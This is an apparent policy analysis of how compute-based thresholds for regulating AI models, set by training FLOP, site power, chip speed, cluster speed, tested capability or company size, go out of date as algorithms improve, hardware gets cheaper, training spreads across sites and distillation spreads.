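Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Some of the studies behind that guess pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the compute fell. Others fit a statistical model that links compute, ability and release date across many models. Both methods suffer from a shortage of data, because developers rarely publish their training compute.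 GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could read this as a 244-million-fold (5^12) improvement in a year.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that put the halving time at six to eight months, equivalent to about three- to fourfold progress a year. These three agree less than they seem to, because they don't all measure training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of running models and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model yet to reach each level of ability. Its average depends on weights the author chose by judgement.

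If compute needs halve every eight months, they fall tenfold in about 27 months. On Ho's best guess, they halve every 3.6 months and so fall tenfold in about 12.

| Fall per year | Halving time | Time to fall tenfold | FLOP needed in two years to match a 10^26 model of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 12 months | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.8× (eight-month halving) | 8 months | 27 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
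| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10^24 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 2.1 months | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

A 20 MW site with Abilene's chips would need about 174 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, the same site could produce an equally capable model in 17 days next year and in under two days the year after.

Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over an older design was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most gains grow with scale like this, much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs, and a developer with a small cluster would see less of it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the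 study extrapolates to 10^23. This uncertainty is a good reason not to write a fixed rate of decline into a statute.

### Missing cheap models and covering old ones

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a threshold set at today's frontier would be a twenty-fifth of the frontier in two years, and it would cover many models no longer among the most advanced. Meanwhile, on Ho's best guess, a developer could match today's frontier model with a hundredth of the compute, which would fall below the threshold and leave the developer with no duties.

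Covering older models is a mistake only for some purposes. If a law is meant to find new and unexpected dangers, officials should concentrate on the frontier, and the threshold should rise. If it is meant to control a known ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model that is two years behind. Raising the threshold exempts older models that are unlikely to pose new dangers, but it also exempts more models with the known dangerous ability, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

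Most people will not need to retrain a dangerous model, because they can download one. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A training threshold can put duties on an open model's developer, if the law reaches that developer, but not on the people who later download the model.

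### Faster chips

A faster chip makes 10^26 operations cheaper, so more companies can reach a threshold, but it doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more capable. For this reason, Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, objects to the EU AI Act's requirement that the Commission take "increased hardware efficiency" into account when it updates the 10^25 presumption. Heim would adjust the figure, if at all, for better algorithms.

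Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The estimate covers 24 types of chip, weighted by sales. It uses the speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so performance on real work may differ. But performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

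This trend weakens any rule that applies only to models above both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, a price Heim called optimistic in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed would cost about $125 million. If rental prices fell in line with Epoch AI's trend, the cost would drop below $100 million in about seven months. The run would then no longer have met the test in SB 1047, which required both 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million.

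Thresholds in megawatts become outdated as chips improve, as well as when algorithms do. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's own power figures that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s on 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million on 1.9 GW two years later. That is a rise from about 500 to 900 H100 equivalents per megawatt, or roughly a third more each year. If algorithms also improved tenfold a year, the effective compute available from each megawatt would grow about 13-fold a year. The 20 MW threshold in the moratorium bill would then be out of date sooner than a FLOP threshold that Congress set on the same day.

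Unless officials raise it, a fixed limit on chip speed eventually covers ordinary products, because chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016. Buyers can also avoid the limit by combining many slower chips.

Cluster thresholds keep working longer because they are set in calculations per second, whatever the hardware. But a site needs less power to reach them as chips become more efficient. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports that rate of improvement for leading chips. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 120 MW of site power with Abilene's chips, and would take about 44 MW in three years if efficiency rose at that rate. A speed threshold also doesn't cover how long a training run lasts, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch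 AI.

### Compute spent after initial training

After pre-training, developers improve a model in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until recently, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In September 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave developers a reason to use much more compute for post-training.

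Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. In its GPT-4.5 example, a developer might spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and get the same results, with post-training spending unchanged at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests.

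SB 53 and the European rules count reinforcement learning towards a model's total, which stops developers from leaving it out. In this example, the total would still fall from $202 million to $22 million, so a model could drop below the threshold even with every operation counted. But the saving may be largely a one-off. Post-training compute was growing so fast in 2025 that Epoch AI expected it to become a large share of the budget within about a year, after which further gains would again need bigger totals.

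Training thresholds do not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, so reasoning for 10,000 tokens in each of 1,000 attempts at a task takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or three million times as many. Repeated attempts help most when a user can easily tell which one worked, as a hacker often can by running the code.

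GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* says that inference does not need the large, centralised sites that pre-training needs. Cluster speed is also becoming a poorer guide to how much work AI agents can do. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Capability tests can account for inference compute, but only if the evaluator gives the model a realistic amount of it. A model that fails with one short attempt may succeed with a thousand long ones, so a law that relies on tests should specify how much compute the evaluator must allow.

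### Training across several sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse: distributed training, in which one company links several of its own clusters, and decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines.

Distributed training looks practical at very large scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10 GW training run could be split across 23 American sites linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. Each site would process part of a batch of data for about five seconds, and the sites would then combine their results in under a quarter of a second. Training would take at most 5% longer, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. This is a design study, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while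 they can get enough power.

Such a network would not be hard to find, because even its smallest site would draw 300 MW and hold about 110,000 of Abilene's chips, enough to exceed the 10^20 threshold alone. But twelve 100 MW sites could each stay below that threshold and together perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Biden's 2023 order would not have covered them, but the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal could have counted them as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

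Newer methods need much less communication. With DiLoCo, a technique from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing what it has learned. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which sites don't have to wait for one another. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, conventional training did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for training split into 16 independent groups. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, although the physical experiments used only thousands of chips. Google wanted to cope with broken hardware, so companies may adopt loosely linked training even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation.

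Decentralised training over the internet is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models, but that their compute had grown about 20-fold a year. The largest active network, Templar, achieved 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed it would pass 10^25 FLOP in about four months and 10^26 in three and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will gather enough machines to reach the frontier this decade.

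A training threshold still applies in principle, because it counts the whole run wherever it happens. But finding someone to comply is hard, because a volunteer network may have no revenue, no large site and no single operator who knows the run's total size.

### Distillation from stronger models

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models with a sixth of the training data, but its developers also used methods other than distillation.

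Smaller distilled models also retain less of the original model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Developers can shrink a model much further if it only needs to keep a narrow skill, which matters for safety because a dangerous ability may be narrow.

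The final step takes very little compute. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Using the formula from the European guidelines:

- training = 6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP
- generating the answers = 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 4 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

One rack of 72 Abilene chips could train the distilled model in about three hours. The European rules also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that adds almost nothing here. The developer's main saving is the compute that trained DeepSeek-R1, which no threshold adds to the new model's total. Testing the finished model is the most direct way to find out what it has learned, although a distilled model may do better on familiar tests than in ordinary use.

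Estimates of algorithmic progress may already include some of the savings from distillation, so multiplying the two rates together would exaggerate the decline.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim defends training compute as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine, not which ones they should ban. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and they cannot easily cut it without making the model weaker. Cloud providers can check it without seeing the model's design, and small companies rarely use enough to be affected.

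Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues for testing every model above a compute threshold, then restricting only those that prove dangerous. Without the threshold, start-ups would have to pay for expensive tests on thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, replies that this reasoning belongs to a period when developers improved models mainly by pre-training larger ones, so regulators could predict which companies would reach the frontier and roughly what their models would do. Caputo argues that a shortage of good training data may end that period, and that reasoning models offer another route to progress. More companies could then reach the frontier in ways that regulators do not track.

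DeepSeek-R1 supports Caputo's argument. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below even the European line, yet it came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, and Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is ten times higher. Compute is also harder for outsiders to check than Heim suggests. Epoch AI had to infer the training compute of two Claude models from their test scores, which is the reverse of using compute to predict ability.

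But a compute threshold only has to include the dangerous models, not rank them correctly. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 but was still worth testing, a low enough threshold would include both. The fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute also suggests that scale still matters. Caputo's evidence is therefore stronger against a high, fixed threshold than against a low one that officials revise and can override.

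### Keeping a trigger up to date

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, while in California officials recommend changes each year but the legislature has to adopt them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, even a threshold that was right when it was set will be about three times too high after six months.

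Lowering the compute threshold works only for a while. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, so a much lower threshold would cover many harmless ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be within reach of one H100 running for a year in just under four years. If the compute needed halved every eight months, it would take nearly nine years.

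Combining triggers helps if meeting any one of them is enough. A law could cover a model that used 10^26 operations, matched a listed model on specified tests, or came from a company above a spending limit. If the law required all three, a single outdated trigger could exempt a developer. Lawmakers could also set different thresholds for different dangers, as Biden's order did for biology.

A definition relative to the state of the art, like the one in Biden's order on federal land, never needs a new numerical threshold. It keeps the rules focused on the most advanced models, but the duties attached to a model end once rivals overtake it, even if it can still help someone build a weapon. A law meant to control a known danger should instead compare models with a fixed level of ability. Officials would then need something easier to check, such as compute, large-scale use or a credible outside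 report, to decide which models to test.

The table below assumes that the law uses a fixed number and that nobody updates it.

| Trigger | Better algorithms | Faster chips | More compute after pre-training | Several sites | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | Fails: the same site can train ever more capable models | Weakens: each megawatt supports more compute | Weakens: power use does not reveal the workload | Fails: a developer can use several smaller sites | Fails: a single rack may be enough |
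| Chip speed | Weakens: slower chips can train more capable models | Weakens: ordinary chips come to exceed the limit | Weakens: memory can matter more than speed | Holds: the limit applies to each chip anywhere | Fails: a few older chips may be enough |
| Cluster FLOP/s | Weakens: smaller clusters become sufficient | Mostly holds: it counts capacity on any hardware, but covers more sites | Weakens: speed does not show what agents can do | Fails unless linked sites count as one | Fails: the work fits on a tiny cluster |
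| Training FLOP | Fails: equally capable models drop below the line | Holds: the same calculations give the same model | Weakens: it leaves out inference | Holds: it counts the whole run, though checking is harder | Fails: it leaves out the stronger model's training |
| Tested capability | Holds: the method of training is irrelevant | Holds: the hardware is irrelevant | Holds if testers allow a realistic compute budget | Holds if someone is responsible for the model | Mostly holds: test scores may flatter the model |
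| Company size | Weakens: smaller firms can afford dangerous models | Weakens: each dollar buys more compute | Holds: the firm is covered however it uses its chips | Holds for one firm, fails for volunteers | Fails: a small firm can copy a large one's model |
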